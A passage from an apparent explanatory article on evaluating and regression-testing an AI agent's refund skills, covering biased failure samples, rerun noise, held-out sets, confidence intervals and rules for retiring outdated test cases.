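Past failures are not a representative sample of future requests. Suppose the shop's procedure handles 88% of requests correctly and the shop collects 40 of its failures. The procedure starts with a score of zero on those 40 because the shop selected only requests it had failed. After repairs it may pass all 40, but neither score estimates its success rate in deployment.

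Even the improvement may not be real. If the agent fails each of the 40 requests only a third of the time, rerunning it unchanged would produce about 27 passes, so a useless edit would seem to raise the score from 0% to 67%. The shop can avoid this mistake by rerunning the old version alongside the new one.

The failures the shop hears about are also a biased sample. Anthropic notes that user feedback is sparse and skews towards severe problems. A test set built from complaints will also contain too few overpayments.

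Repeated tuning on the retained cases brings back selection bias, and the edits may also overfit to those cases. In Yi and colleagues' experiment, skills accepted without repair passed 91.0% of held-out reworded tests, while those that needed three repairs passed 85.4%. Harder edits probably needed more repairs, so tuning may not explain the whole difference.

Old test cases can also become outdated. If the shop extends its returns period from 30 days to 60, a test that expects a refusal on day 45 will block a correct procedure. For one of Vo and colleagues' two skills, saved expected values would have been wrong in 80 of 120 runs because the underlying data had changed. They avoid this by leaving placeholders in the test and computing the expected values separately for each run. The kettle test can keep its fixed $40 because it uses its own frozen database.

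### Keeping the cases useful

The shop can use its retained cases to decide whether to accept an edit, and use other data to estimate its success rate. Anthropic's *continuous evals in ci* recommends running 20 to 50 real tasks on a schedule and whenever someone changes a skill. If the shop ran each of 40 cases eight times, every edit would require 320 runs. The suite should also include requests that the procedure already handles well, since an edit meant to fix failures can break them. *Pioneer Agent* (2026) adds 30% to 100% as many passing cases as there are failures.

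The shop still needs a held-out set to estimate its success rate. All versions of one incident should go on the same side of the split. If the kettle request is in the suite and its rewording is in the held-out set, that set is no longer independent.

A held-out set also becomes outdated, so the shop should regularly draw a new random sample of live refunds and have a person grade them. If 12 of 100 are wrong, the 95% confidence interval for the failure rate is about 7% to 20%. The shop should record this estimate before adding the 12 failures to the suite. Once it has used those failures to make repairs, the sample can't serve as a held-out set.

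The shop also needs rules for retiring test cases, because a wrong test can block a correct fix. Yi and colleagues deliberately recorded faulty outputs as correct for 60 skills, then proposed the right fix for each. The tests blocked 31% of the fixes. Retiring a test when it contradicted an edit whose answer was known to be correct reduced this to 8%. That rule requires a trustworthy answer from a source other than the tests, which for the shop means the order and the current returns policy.

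Self-Regression-Test also discards any new test that the current version fails, to avoid treating accepted behaviour as a fault. This rule would cause trouble if the shop copied it. The kettle test fails until someone repairs the script, so the rule would discard it when the shop needs it most. The shop should let a person approve such a test and add it together with the repair.

The shop should remove a case from the suite only when it has deliberately changed the behaviour the case protects, and someone should record the reason and write a replacement. A failure on the edit under review is not a reason to remove a case, and neither is a long run of passes, at least for a severe case. The kettle test, for example, may pass for a year and then catch the next change of unit.
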